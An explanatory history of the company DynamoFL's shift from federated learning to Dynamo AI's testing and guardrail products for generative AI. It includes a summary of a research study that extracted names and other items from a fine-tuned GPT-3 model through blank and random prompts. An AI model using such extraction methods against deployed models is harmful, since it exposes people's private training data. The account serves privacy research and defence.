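# How DynamoFL became Dynamo AI: from federated learning to compliance tools for generative AI

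## What did DynamoFL sell before it turned to generative AI?

Two researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded the software company DynamoFL in 2021 to sell federated learning, a way of training a shared model without collecting the data in one place. During 2023 the company turned to large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict and generate language, and began testing them for leaks of private data. On 16 April 2024 *DynamoFL Evolves to Dynamo AI*, by chief executive Vaikkunth Mugunthan (2024), announced a new name and a wider set of products for companies that want to use generative AI without breaking the law or losing control of their data.

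Those later products involve fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset, as when a bank trains a general LLM on its own customer correspondence. They also involve red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave, and guardrails, which check a model's inputs or outputs while people use it and enforce a policy, for example by blocking a chatbot's answer when it contains an account number. In the renaming announcement, Mugunthan called the original business a "differentially private federated learning platform".

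### Training on data that stays where it is

A machine-learning model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit the examples. Developers usually copy all the examples into one data centre to do this. At Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed an alternative in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and named it federated learning. They were thinking of phones, which hold photos and typed text that are useful for training, though much of it is too private to upload. In their method, a central server coordinates many data holders, called clients, in rounds.

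1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each client trains that model for a while on its own records, which never leave it.
3. Each client sends its changed parameters back.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to clients with more records, and starts the next round from the average.

The average in the last step is

w = Σ (n_k/n) · w_k

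where w_k is the model that client k sends back, n_k is the number of records client k holds, and n is the total number of records.

Suppose three banks want a common fraud detector and hold 100, 300 and 600 records. Each bank's weight is its share of the 1,000 records, so the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If one parameter after local training is 2.0 in the smallest bank's model, 1.0 in the middle one's and 0.5 in the largest one's, the server computes 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. A plain average would be about 1.17, because it would give the bank with 100 records the same weight as the bank with 600. The server computes the weighted average for every other parameter too and sends the results back to all three banks, which train again from there.

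Averaging the parameters of separately trained models doesn't generally give a usable model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged them. The average was bad when the two models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it fitted the full training set better than either original model did. This is why every client receives the same model at the start of each round.

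### Why local data can still leak

Federated learning leaves the records where they are but sends out model parameters, which contain information about the records used to train them. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that an update to a simple bag-of-words model can reveal exactly which words a user has typed.

The two smaller banks could also work out the largest bank's model by sharing their figures. They know their own contributions to the average, 0.2 and 0.3, and the average itself, 0.8, so the largest bank must have contributed 0.3. Dividing that by its weight of 0.6 gives its parameter, 0.5. Repeating this for every parameter gives them the whole model. Mugunthan, Peraire-Bueno and Kagal (2020), in *PrivacyFL*, identified this weakness, which lets all the clients but one collude to expose the one left out. An attacker can then try to reconstruct training data from the model,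 or to work out whether a given person's record was in that data.

Federated learning algorithms alone are "not formally or practically privacy preserving", according to *pfl-research* (Granqvist, Song and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple. Someone with access to the server can inspect a single client's update before it is averaged with the others, and someone with access to the finished model can extract information from it after release. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing each one, helps with the first risk but not the second. The US standards agency NIST warns that a finished model can reveal whole images and snippets of text from its training data. The strongest known remedy, according to NIST, is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a computation's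 output.

The formal definition compares two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one person's record. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as training with some deliberate noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

This means that any given result must be almost as likely without your record as with it, so nobody can learn much about you from the result. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. At ε = 0.1, your record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11 per cent. At ε = 1 it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7, and at ε = 8 by up to nearly 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee. The number δ (delta) loosens this limit slightly, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as a small failure probability.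 A smaller ε requires more noise. In one standard method the spread of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the result, so halving ε doubles the noise and makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### From a doctoral thesis to a company

The fullest account of the founding is *DynamoFL*, a December 2022 case study from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Mugunthan took his doctorate at CSAIL, and DynamoFL was a member of its startup programme, so the case study promotes both the laboratory and the company. Much of it is also Mugunthan's own recollection. According to the case study, he began his graduate work on theoretical privacy under the research scientist Lalana Kagal. A poster session led to a summer internship at the bank JPMorgan, where he was introduced to federated learning and the demand for it in industry.

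The work that followed was practical in aim. PrivacyFL, which he built with Kagal and Anton Peraire-Bueno, is a simulator. A hospital or a bank can use it to find out, before committing to anything, whether joining a federation would improve its model and what that would cost in time and privacy. In one run Mugunthan and colleagues placed three imaginary clients in Boston, Singapore and New York, with the server closest to New York. Boston waited 4.3 seconds for the averaged model while Singapore took part and 0.9 seconds once Singapore had dropped out. In another they varied ε on a small set of handwritten digits. Accuracy rose with ε, as it should when there is less noise, but hardly differed between ε = 1 and ε = 8, so in that test the far weaker guarantee bought almost nothing. (One sentence in the paper has a smaller ε meaning less noise, which is a slip; the paper's own formula has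 it the right way round.)

These were laptop experiments on toy data. They assumed that clients follow the rules but try to learn what they can about other clients. The three researchers left cheating clients and trials with pilot partners for later work.

To turn the simulator into a product, Mugunthan hired a contractor to build a simple prototype. When that went well, he brought in an MIT colleague, Christian Lau, as co-founder. Companies that had seen his work tried to hire him to build federated systems for them, and he told MIT CSAIL that this made him confident he could earn the trust of large firms. Y Combinator's *Dynamo AI* lists 2021 as the founding year and Winter 2022 as the batch in which the company joined the startup accelerator, which invests in the startups it admits.

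Mugunthan's doctoral thesis, *A Practical Approach to Federated Learning* (2022), came after the company was founded. It presents two systems of his own, PrivacyFL and DynamoFL, and describes DynamoFL as "an easy-to-use production-level system" for federated learning. This supports the case study's claim that the business grew out of the last chapter of his doctorate. The thesis also lists attacks that reveal clients' data among the obstacles to using federated learning, which shows that he knew the technique's limits.

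Nexus Venture Partners led DynamoFL's seed round in 2022, and Samsung Next joined it. Samsung Next's *Why we invested in DynamoFL, a federated learning platform for AI* puts the round at $4.1 million. The company's own figure was $4.2 million, as Jose reported in *Entrepreneur India* when DynamoFL closed a further $15.1 million round the next year. MIT CSAIL adds that investors valued the company at $35 million before Mugunthan had finished his doctorate, but the only visible source for that number is the company.

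### FedLTN, or how to send less

Federated learning generates a lot of traffic because the whole model goes from the server to the clients and back in every round, and training can take hundreds of rounds. The resulting model is also an average, so it may work poorly for a client with unusual data. *FedLTN*, which appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022, addressed both problems at once. Mugunthan, Lin, Kagal and Lau were among its six authors.

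FedLTN (LTN stands for "lottery ticket network") starts from the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a large neural network contains a much smaller one that can perform just as well. The smaller network is found by pruning, which means removing some of the connections, checking that accuracy is still above a threshold, and repeating. In an earlier federated version, each client pruned the model as soon as it arrived from the server, then reset the remaining parameters to their original values. In FedLTN, the client trains the model before pruning it and skips the reset. A freshly trained model meets the accuracy threshold more often, so pruning goes faster. Each client also keeps the layers that record statistics about its own data instead of sharing them, so its model is partly fitted to its own circumstances.

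Zewe (2022) reported the results in *Collaborative machine learning that preserves privacy*, an article for MIT's own news office. In one simulation, FedLTN produced a 5-megabyte model that was as accurate as the 45-megabyte model produced by a conventional federated method. In another, FedLTN needed 4,500 megabytes of communication to train one model, while a leading rival technique needed 12,000. These large savings came from tests on standard collections of small pictures, and in the CIFAR-10 simulations each client had only 50 training images. The tests are evidence that the idea works, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform on a bank's transaction records or images from a car's cameras.

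According to Zewe, Mugunthan was working to build FedLTN into DynamoFL's product. It is unclear whether he finished, but DynamoFL promised very similar gains in an undated sales flyer, *Next-Generation Personalized AI*: 10 per cent higher accuracy and a memory footprint ten times smaller. The footnote to these figures cites the same two image collections and base model as the FedLTN experiments. It also mentions similar results on other tasks, including next-word prediction and news recommendation, but gives no figures for them.

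### The case the company made to customers

Google, Apple and Meta run their own federated learning systems (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, *Federated Learning in Practice*, 2024). Mugunthan saw an opening among companies that would rather buy such a system than build one, and MIT CSAIL described the product as a "plug and play" tool. It was for federations of institutions with their own data centres and for federations of devices, the two kinds that Granqvist and colleagues distinguish.

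The example of the institutional kind was a bank with customers in several countries. It might want to train a chatbot on all of their data, but privacy law restricts moving that data across borders. With DynamoFL, the model would go to local servers in each country and the data would stay there. MIT CSAIL wrote that this came with "guaranteed legal compliance" and no risk to client data, which is more than the technique can deliver. Keeping records in the country may well satisfy the limits on exporting them, but the trained model could still leak them, a problem Mugunthan had published on two years earlier.

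DynamoFL's pitch for cars was mostly about cost. A self-driving car's sensors can produce terabytes of video an hour, by the case study's estimate, and sending all of it to the carmaker would be prohibitively expensive. Training on the car's own computer and sending only the model avoids most of that cost, and it keeps footage of pedestrians off the carmaker's servers. This was the stronger of the two pitches because saving money matters even to a customer who doesn't care about privacy. FedLTN's smaller models would have reduced the amount of data sent even further.

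Investors seem to have cared most about personalisation. Samsung Next, a shareholder with an obvious reason to make the claim, wrote that none of DynamoFL's competitors offered it on a federated platform, but gave no comparison to support this. It also cited the consultancy McKinsey for the claim that companies which excel at personalised machine learning earn 40 per cent more revenue than competitors. DynamoFL's flyer quotes McKinsey as making a narrower claim, that companies good at personalisation of any kind earn 40 per cent more *from those activities* than average players do.

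The company's public pitch emphasized keeping data local, lower transfer costs and better-fitting models. Differential privacy does not appear in the case study, the investment note or the flyer, though Mugunthan listed it first when describing the platform in 2024. The product may well have included it earlier, because PrivacyFL had offered it since 2020.

MIT CSAIL reported that Fortune 500 businesses were testing the tool, and Samsung Next mentioned "key pilot customers", but neither named any. Mugunthan told CSAIL that he wanted people to think of DynamoFL first for privacy-preserving machine learning, personalised machine learning and federated learning. His list did not include generative AI, and the only chatbot in the case study is the hypothetical one at the bank.

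## How did the company move into large language models in 2023?

On 28 March 2023, DynamoFL published *Maximizing the ROI of Large Language Models for the Large Enterprise* (Mugunthan, 2023), a clear sign that it was turning to LLMs. Mugunthan wrote it for large companies that wanted to use LLMs but worried about their data. The week before, a fault at OpenAI had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

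Mugunthan warned that a firm's staff might paste secrets into an outside chatbot, as when an engineer asks one to write the abstract of a confidential patent application. He suggested that the firm run an LLM on its own servers instead. To make that LLM good enough for staff to prefer it, he said, the firm would need a lot of data about the tasks they do, and federated learning would let it use data that its divisions or foreign branches couldn't pool. The finished model might reveal its training text, but differential privacy would make this harder.

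The market was new, but the company already knew both techniques. Mugunthan did not yet offer to test models for leaks, though he cited the kind of research such a product would rely on. In 2021 researchers had sent random queries to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered 604 memorised passages, 46 of which contained names or contact details.

An undated job advert, Dynamo AI's *ML Research Engineer*, describes both the old business and the new one. It mentions DynamoFL's place among the top 100 AI startups of 2023, so it must have been written after CB Insights' *AI 100* (2023) came out on 20 June. The company wanted someone with deep knowledge of LLMs but didn't require extensive experience of federated learning, even though it said its main products "revolve around federated, distributed, and privacy-centric learning". The March post puts the start of the pivot well before the end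 of 2023, the date Woods (2024) gives in a second case study for MIT CSAIL.

### The investigation of OpenAI

On 13 July the *Washington Post* reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI. The agency had sent the company a 20-page letter asking about its products, privacy safeguards and data security. It had not announced the investigation, and a spokesperson declined to comment, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained of a "leak". The FTC normally keeps such investigations secret and closes many without taking action, according to *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, a commentary on the letter by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

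Some of the questions in the FTC's letter to OpenAI were relevant to DynamoFL's business. The FTC asked how OpenAI kept personal information out of its models' answers, and about the fault that had exposed the chat titles. It also asked about companies that reach OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API), which lets one firm's software use another's. It wanted to know what limits OpenAI put on fine-tuning by these companies where it could endanger users' data. Much of the letter had little to do with DynamoFL's business, including questions about how OpenAI advertised its models and what it did about false statements they generated about people.

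Five days after the news broke, DynamoFL published *FTC Evaluates OpenAI*, by Saxena (2023), its head of product marketing and partnerships. She mistakenly wrote that the FTC had "announced" the investigation. The research paper that followed on 31 July, whose policy passages she also wrote, contains the same mistake. The investigation gave DynamoFL an occasion to publish, but the company probably had the idea earlier. According to Saxena, its researchers had already been evaluating OpenAI's API, and Mugunthan had warned in March about leaks from trained models.

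### What the researchers did to GPT-3

The paper was *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*, by Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023). All seven authors, including both founders, worked for DynamoFL, though the copy now online gives the company's later name. They ran a data extraction test, an attempt to make a model reveal content from its training data. They assumed an attacker who could send prompts to a fine-tuned model and read its answers but could not look inside it.

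The model was Curie, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI that customers could fine-tune through the API. The team trained it on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A federal regulator had published the emails during an investigation in 2002, and privacy researchers often use them because few other large collections of real business email are public.

In the main test, the team fine-tuned Curie to sort emails into seven folders, such as personal matters and online trading. They then sent it 1,800 prompts, half of them blank and half of them random snippets of web text, and collected the names, dates and similar items in its answers. They also sent 1,800 prompts to Curie without the fine-tuning and removed any items that both versions produced, since a model can produce a common name like "John" without learning it from the Enron emails. Of the remaining items, 257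 matched the training emails.

| Kind of item | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 92 | Enron North America, C-SPAN |
| Numbers | 55 | 8/1/99, 5/21/2000 |
| People | 51 | Jeffrey K. Skilling |
| Countries, states and cities | 28 | Palo Alto, Turkmenistan |
| Dollar amounts | 28 | 19 million, 29.95 |
| Facilities | 3 | the Houston Astrodome, Enron Field |
| Total | 257 | |

(The text of the paper has 256, but the rows add up to 257.)

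Sun and colleagues also reported that they recovered 4.06 per cent of the items in the training emails (recall), and that 2.45 per cent of the candidate items were really in those emails (precision). These figures imply that the model produced roughly 10,500 candidates, of which more than 10,200 were wrong. The researchers could pick out the 257 correct ones because they had the emails to compare them with. A real attacker would not have the emails, and so would have no easy way to tell a leaked name from an invented one.

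Many of the 257 items were also not personal data in the ordinary sense. The paper's definition includes anything that could help identify a person when combined with other facts. There is good reason for this breadth, since gender, birth date and postcode are each harmless but together can single out 63 to 87 per cent of a population. However, the team counted items individually, whether or not the model had connected them with anybody. The count included "Turkmenistan" and "29.95", which identify no one. Only a fifth of the items were people's names, and the best known of these, Skilling, had been Enron's chief executive.

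### Finishing other people's emails

The second test was closer to a product that an office might use. The team fine-tuned Curie on 149 Enron emails to write the body of an email from its subject line, and asked it for five emails per subject. They recovered 236 items using the 149 subject lines from the training set, and 223 using 255 subject lines from outside it. Recall was about 27 per cent in both cases.

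The 223 items are the most worrying result in the paper. They suggest that an employee writing about something new could receive names and dates from a colleague's old correspondence without attempting an attack. These figures are less reliable than those from the first test, though. This time the researchers did not subtract what the untuned model produced, because so many of the items obviously looked like Enron's. At least a quarter of the items in each set were dates, some of which a model could produce by chance, and the examples of leaked people wrongly include Sempra, an energy company.

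The paper also contradicts itself about precision and recall. Its table gives precision as 13.16 per cent for the training subjects and 5.71 per cent for the new ones, but its text swaps these figures. It also swaps the recall figures, 27.83 and 26.29 per cent. The table is probably right. Both recall figures should be based on the same total number of items in the same 149 emails, and dividing each count by its recall in the table gives about 848 both times. The recall figures in the text give totals of roughly 900 and 800.

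### How much the study proved

The study did show memorisation. In the first test, the fine-tuned model produced Enron names that the untuned model had not, in answer to prompts that gave no hint of them. The subtraction was a sensible but incomplete control, because 1,800 answers can't reveal everything a model knows. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, warn that a model may have learned well-known public collections such as Enron's emails during its original training. Fine-tuning may then only make that information easier to extract. Testing with a company's private files would show more clearly what fine-tuning itself adds.

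Sun and colleagues had reasons for concern that didn't depend on the exact count. OpenAI did not disclose how its fine-tuning worked, so customers had to test it to know whether it protected their data. As far as they knew, nobody had previously published an extraction attack on a fine-tuned GPT-3 model or on any other company's closed fine-tuning service. Earlier research had found that larger models memorise more, and providers were considering offering fine-tuning for larger models. The researchers expected data breaches, lawsuits and fines if nothing changed, and proposed further work on differential privacy and on removing personal data before training.

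Later research supports the worry that fine-tuned models can leak personal data. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that needs only a person's name. It recovered 58.1 per cent of the targeted Enron email addresses from a fine-tuned model, compared with 14.0 per cent from the model before fine-tuning. However, in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on hospital records did not consistently increase leaks of names from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

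### From a result to a sales pitch

Customers heard about the result before they could read the paper. In her post of 18 July, Saxena wrote that the team had extracted 257 pieces of personal information, including "the names of C-Suite executives, Fortune 500 corporations, and private contract values". She did not mention that about 39 of every 40 candidates were wrong. The dollar amounts that the paper gives as examples are not linked to any contract, and the emails had been public for two decades.

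In its funding announcement on 16 August, DynamoFL (2023) told the press that its team had shown how "sensitive details" about executives and companies "could be easily extracted" from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. This was a broader claim than in July, when the company had described the extracted details as names. "Easily" is a fair description of the prompts, which took no skill and no knowledge of Enron, but it leaves out the work of finding the true items among the false ones.

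Saxena's post also advertised a product that DynamoFL had lacked in March, a "privacy evaluation suite" that attacks a customer's model and measures what leaks. She argued that companies needed it because of the law, and cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 32 of the GDPR does require regular testing of the measures that protect personal data. She also wrote that laws like the GDPR make companies document their protections and weaknesses, but her footnote for this claim cites the FTC's letter, a demand from an American agency to a single company.

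Her advice on remedies also differed from the paper's. Sun and colleagues thought removing personal data before training was worth exploring, but she told customers that this often isn't enough, because software misses some of the data and outsiders can sometimes link what is left to a person. This argument also suited her company's commercial interests, since it had a different product to sell.

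### What the investors paid for

The $15.1 million was a Series A, the round that usually follows a startup's seed funding, and it brought the company's total funding to $19.3 million. Nexus Venture Partners, which had led the seed round, co-led this one with Canapi Ventures, a fund that invests in financial technology and introduces its startups to a network of banks. Formus Capital and Soma Capital also took part. Several individuals who knew the subject from the buyer's side invested too, including Vojtech Jina, Apple's head of privacy-preserving machine learning, and Tolga Erbay, Dropbox's head of governance, risk and compliance.

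According to Jose in *DynamoFL Raises $15.1 Million In Series A Funding*, most of the money was for hiring machine-learning scientists and privacy experts. The company also planned to help Indian financial firms prepare for an upcoming digital law. Banks had been the main example in its pitch for federated learning, and it still wanted them as customers.

Customers could buy the whole package or any of three modules: the privacy evaluation suite, differential privacy and federated learning. The evaluation suite made any company with an LLM and sensitive data a possible customer. Federated learning is useful only to an organisation that has data in several places and is willing to train a model across them. The suite can test a finished model for data leaks, even if the customer fine-tuned it through OpenAI and DynamoFL had no part in building it.

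DynamoFL said that "Fortune 500 companies in finance, electronics, insurance and automotive sectors" used its technology to train LLMs on internal data, but it did not identify any of them. It also overstated companies' legal obligations by saying that the GDPR, the EU's AI Act, "similar initiatives in China and India" and American AI laws require them to set out the risk of data leaks. Of the laws it named, only the GDPR was in force. The company itself called the AI Act "impending", and the announcement did not specify which American laws it meant.

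The company now called itself "the world's leading enterprise solution for privacy-preserving Generative AI". Eight months earlier, Mugunthan had described a "personalized federated learning solution" to MIT CSAIL. The funding announcement does not mention personalisation, which had attracted Samsung Next, and federated learning had become one of the techniques in a larger product.

Federated learning soon disappeared from some descriptions of the company. Around October 2023 DynamoFL and nine other startups joined a six-week programme run by the cable and media group Comcast, according to *AI Innovator Selected for Highly Competitive National Accelerator*, an article by DynamoFL's law firm, Procopio. The programme's own listing, Comcast NBCUniversal LIFT Labs' *Dynamo FL*, says the company finds and fixes "enterprise data security vulnerabilities in Generative AI applications" and does not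 mention federated learning.

The customer's problem had changed much less than the technology. In 2022 a bank came to DynamoFL to train a model without exposing its clients' data, and in 2023 because it feared that its LLM would expose that data. This fits Mugunthan's account of the new name in April 2024, which said that customers' needs now required the company to "extend our offering beyond privacy".

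## Why did it become Dynamo AI, and does its explanation hold?

When DynamoFL became Dynamo AI on 16 April 2024, Mugunthan explained that customers now needed more than private training. According to his announcement, large companies had spent the past year adopting generative AI, which brought new security and privacy problems along with "major regulatory changes". A company could train its model privately and still have to test it, fix any problems it found and supervise the model once people were using it.

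Mugunthan's other reason came from the federated learning business. He wrote that to comply with laws on exporting data, DynamoFL had to run attacks on federated models and show that the models could withstand data extraction and reverse engineering. It also had to make the whole process auditable by regulators.

### The three products

The renamed company sold three products, one for each stage of the work. Before a model is released, DynamoEval tests it for leaks of private data, security weaknesses and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It also produces documentation that follows public guides such as the OWASP Top 10, a list of common security risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

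DynamoEnhance fixes the faults. It includes federated learning, differential privacy, software that removes personally identifiable information (PII) from data, and further safety training. It also includes ways to reduce hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before it answers. DynamoGuard adds guardrails to a model in use and lets the customer audit every exchange.

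A bank preparing a chatbot might use all three. DynamoEval would send it attack prompts, which might reveal that it gives out account numbers from its training data. The bank would then use DynamoEnhance to remove the numbers from the data and retrain the model. If the chatbot still produced an account number after launch, DynamoGuard should block the answer.

Some of this was already on sale in August 2023, when DynamoFL offered three modules alongside its Series A announcement.

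| Module in August 2023 | Product in April 2024 | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy evaluation suite | DynamoEval | Inference: both test for data leaks and produce documentation |
| Differential privacy | DynamoEnhance | The announcement says so |
| Federated learning | DynamoEnhance | The announcement says so |
| No known equivalent | DynamoGuard | Inference: the 2023 offer covers training and testing only |

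DynamoGuard was therefore the largest addition. The tests for hallucinations and security weaknesses also seem to be new, as does the removal of PII. Nine months earlier, Saxena had told customers that removing PII was often insufficient for LLMs. The company could sell it as one protection among several without contradicting him, but it was now selling a method that it had recently compared unfavorably with its own.

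Federated learning had once been the whole business but was now one technique inside one of three products. Mugunthan still promised that the company would "continue to boost its investment" in it, and said federated learning customers would get leakage tests, more advanced differential privacy and better ways to run models privately on their own devices.

### Do the two reasons hold up?

Mugunthan was right that private training can't solve every problem with generative AI. Differential privacy doesn't protect a customer's file that a chatbot looks up to answer a question, because that file was never in the training data. It also doesn't stop the chatbot from inventing an interest rate.

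Woods's 2024 case study for MIT CSAIL includes an example from Kavi Arora, Dynamo AI's head of growth and strategic partnerships. Several financial institutions were setting up internal chatbots for their portfolio managers and wanted only managers at some levels to get certain kinds of insight. Adding noise during training can't enforce a rule about who may ask for what, but a guardrail can. Woods reports that DynamoGuard's customers could write such rules in ordinary language.

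There was also some demand from banks. Neil Underwood, president of Canapi Ventures, an investor in the company, told the Greater Wilmington Business Journal that AI governance was "a hot topic in financial services". But he ranked cybersecurity and fraud as bank leaders' top two priorities. Canapi had made AI governance one of the three themes of the fund that held its stake in Dynamo AI, so he had an interest in promoting it.

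The legal part of the argument is weaker. The announcement doesn't name any of the "major regulatory changes", and the OWASP and MITRE guides are voluntary, though a bank may have excellent reasons to follow them.

The account of federated learning and export law is harder to check, because Mugunthan names no customer, country or regulator, but it makes technical sense. If an outsider can reconstruct personal data from a model, sending the model abroad may amount to sending the data abroad, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that the data won't be reconstructed. Mugunthan's later statement that compliance took a further set of tests also corrects the promise of "guaranteed legal compliance" that MIT CSAIL had reported in 2022.

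However, the announcement seems inconsistent on this point. Mugunthan says that export law had already required DynamoFL to add tests for leaks from federated models, but near the end he lists "data leakage testing for federated models" among the features that the company was still working to introduce. Perhaps its engineers had run such tests by hand for a few customers and were now turning them into a standard feature, which would mean that the demand was real but small. Otherwise, he was describing planned tests as if the company had already added them.

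### Extension or pivot?

Mugunthan presented the change as growth. In his title, he wrote that DynamoFL "evolves", and he described extending its offer beyond "privacy-preserving training". Woods put it more strongly, writing that the company "pivoted" in late 2023 and early 2024 from an exclusive focus on federated learning to a broader set of tools. She wrote that the team had realised customers were also worried about new laws, the risks of launching an AI system and people who might misuse it.

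Both descriptions merge two changes that happened months apart. By the summer of 2023, DynamoFL had moved from federated learning to privacy for LLMs. SiliconANGLE's (2023) coverage of the August funding round called differential privacy the company's method for protecting data and presented federated learning mainly as a way to make language models cheaper to develop. For instance, a retailer with sales logs in three systems could use federated learning to train a model on all of them.

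The company moved from privacy to safety and compliance in general later. It offered no guardrails or tests for hallucinations in Saxena's July post or the August press release. The earliest date for the wider range comes from TrademarkDir's *DYNAMOEVAL Trademark*, which gives 11 January 2024, three months before the announcement, as the company's first use of that product name. The date is the company's own claim, and a product can have a name before it has all its functions, but the date fits Woods's "early 2024" well.

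Woods is therefore roughly right about when the company widened its range, but wrong that it was focusing exclusively on federated learning in late 2023. It had been selling differential privacy and leakage tests for LLMs since the previous summer. Mugunthan's wording is also inaccurate, because DynamoFL went beyond "privacy-preserving training" as soon as it began selling tests.

The two moves overlapped somewhat. Compliance was already a large part of the pitch in August 2023, when Lau, the other founder, said that the company's training and testing tools would "directly address and document compliance requirements". At that time, the failures the company offered to deal with were mostly leaks of private data. By April 2024, they also included false answers, security attacks and misuse by the customer's own staff or clients.

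"Extension" is a fair word for the catalogue, because the company still sold every module from 2023, but "pivot" better describes the business as a whole. Buyers in 2022 came to DynamoFL for federated learning, while a buyer in 2024 could use Dynamo AI's tests and guardrails without training a federated model. Woods mentions federated learning once when describing the products, in brackets, as an example of a way to improve privacy.

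### Two versions of one case study

MIT CSAIL published case studies of the company in 2022 and 2024. Comparing them seems at first to show directly how Mugunthan's aims changed.

| Subject | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The field in which the company wants to be the most trusted name | "FL solutions" | "AI support" |
| What people should think of the company for | "privacy preserving machine learning, personalized machine learning, and federated learning" | "privacy preserving machine learning" |
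| What Fortune 500 firms are testing | "their tool" | "their tools" |
| Named customers | None | Lenovo, Qualcomm and Aisin |

But much of the 2024 text is the 2022 text with small edits. The founding story and the passage about Mugunthan's debt to MIT are nearly the same. In both versions, the company is planning internships and an "ambassador program" with CSAIL. The sentence about Fortune 500 firms is also almost unchanged, so it is weak evidence of what those firms were doing in 2024.

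The most revealing edit is to the statement of the company's goal. Both versions quote it as Mugunthan's own words, but the later one drops federated learning and personalisation and keeps only privacy, the one item on the old list that still suited the new business. Somebody most likely shortened the old quotation, because if Mugunthan had answered afresh in 2024, he would probably have mentioned safety, security or compliance, which the company had just renamed itself to sell. The edit is good evidence that the company or the laboratory no longer wanted to advertise federated learning, but it isn't a new statement from Mugunthan about why.

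Woods adds Arora's explanation of the products, the figure of 45 employees and a passage on the pivot. Woods attributes the realisation that customers had wider worries to Mugunthan, but doesn't quote him. Her account supports his announcement, but it comes from the same people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Where the old name survived

The company did not legally change its name in 2024. TrademarkDir's *DYNAMO AI Trademark* shows that DynamoFL, Inc. applied to register the new name as a trademark on 14 August 2024, four months after announcing it, and claimed to have used it since 11 January. GleanMark's *DYNAMO AI Trademark*, from another directory of US trademark records, gives the same owner and filing date, and both say the US Patent and Trademark Office registered the name on 31 March 2026. Another company, Dynamo Software, had opposed the application, but according to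 GleanMark's *DynamoFL, Inc*, the office's appeal board dismissed the case three weeks before the registration, without ruling out a new one.

The description of the DYNAMO AI trademark covers tests for hallucinations and data leaks, private fine-tuning and guardrails, but not federated learning. The company applied for DYNAMOENHANCE on the same day, and that trademark's description does include federated learning. GleanMark's *DYNAMOENHANCE Trademark* lists the application as abandoned, with a last entry in June 2025. A company can abandon a trademark application and keep selling the product, so this is weak evidence of whether Mugunthan kept his promise to invest.

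Lau also used the legal name in September 2025, when he testified at a House hearing on AI in finance. On the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), he wrote that he represented 'DynamoFL Inc. "Dynamo AI"'. The form carries a warning that knowingly giving false information is a crime, so it is a better source for the legal name than any company web page.

Elsewhere the old name probably survived because changing it was inconvenient. Dynamo AI's undated documentation page *DynamoFL Core SDK* describes a software kit that customers use to connect their own programs to the Dynamo AI platform and to manage models, datasets and tests. The page doesn't mention federated learning. Customers install the kit under the name "dynamofl", and renaming it could break every program that refers to it. Intel's partner brief *Secure, Real-time AI Guardrails at the Device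 Level* (2026) still gives a contact address at dynamofl.com, more than two years after the announcement. Y Combinator's page for Dynamo AI lists Lau as co-founder of Dynamo AI but still lists Mugunthan as chief executive of DynamoFL.

The company also put its new name into old documents, which matters more for dating the change. Saxena's post is dated 18 July 2023, but it now credits the research to "DynamoFL's team" in one sentence and the software to "Dynamo AI" in the next. In two places the new name has no space after it, as might happen after a careless search and replace. Anyone who took the post at face value would conclude that the company was using the name Dynamo AI nine months before announcing it. Because the post has been edited, its wording is also weak evidence of what the company was selling in July 2023. The August press release is more reliable, because the copy distributed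 by a news service at the time still uses the old name throughout.

Similarly, Sun and colleagues revised the GPT-3 paper on 11 and 15 April 2024, just before the announcement. The copy now online gives their employer as "DynamoAI, inc.", although it is still marked "Version 1". They most likely added the new name in one of the April revisions, as part of preparing for the launch.

### Was federated learning too small a market?

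Mugunthan's explanation leaves out the possibility that too few companies wanted to buy federated learning. In 2022, Samsung Next was confident that "the time is right" for a federated learning platform, and thought DynamoFL's could handle millions of devices across several industries. Two years later, the founders had moved federated learning into a product with a different name and dropped "FL" from the company's name.

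Another startup, FEDML, took a very similar path. Named after federated machine learning, it launched a cloud service for generative AI in October 2023. By June 2024 it had renamed itself TensorOpera, and AIwire's *TensorOpera* carried its new slogan, "Your Generative AI Platform at Scale". But it kept federated learning more visible than Dynamo AI did, listing it as one of two flagship products, under the old FedML name and with its own website.

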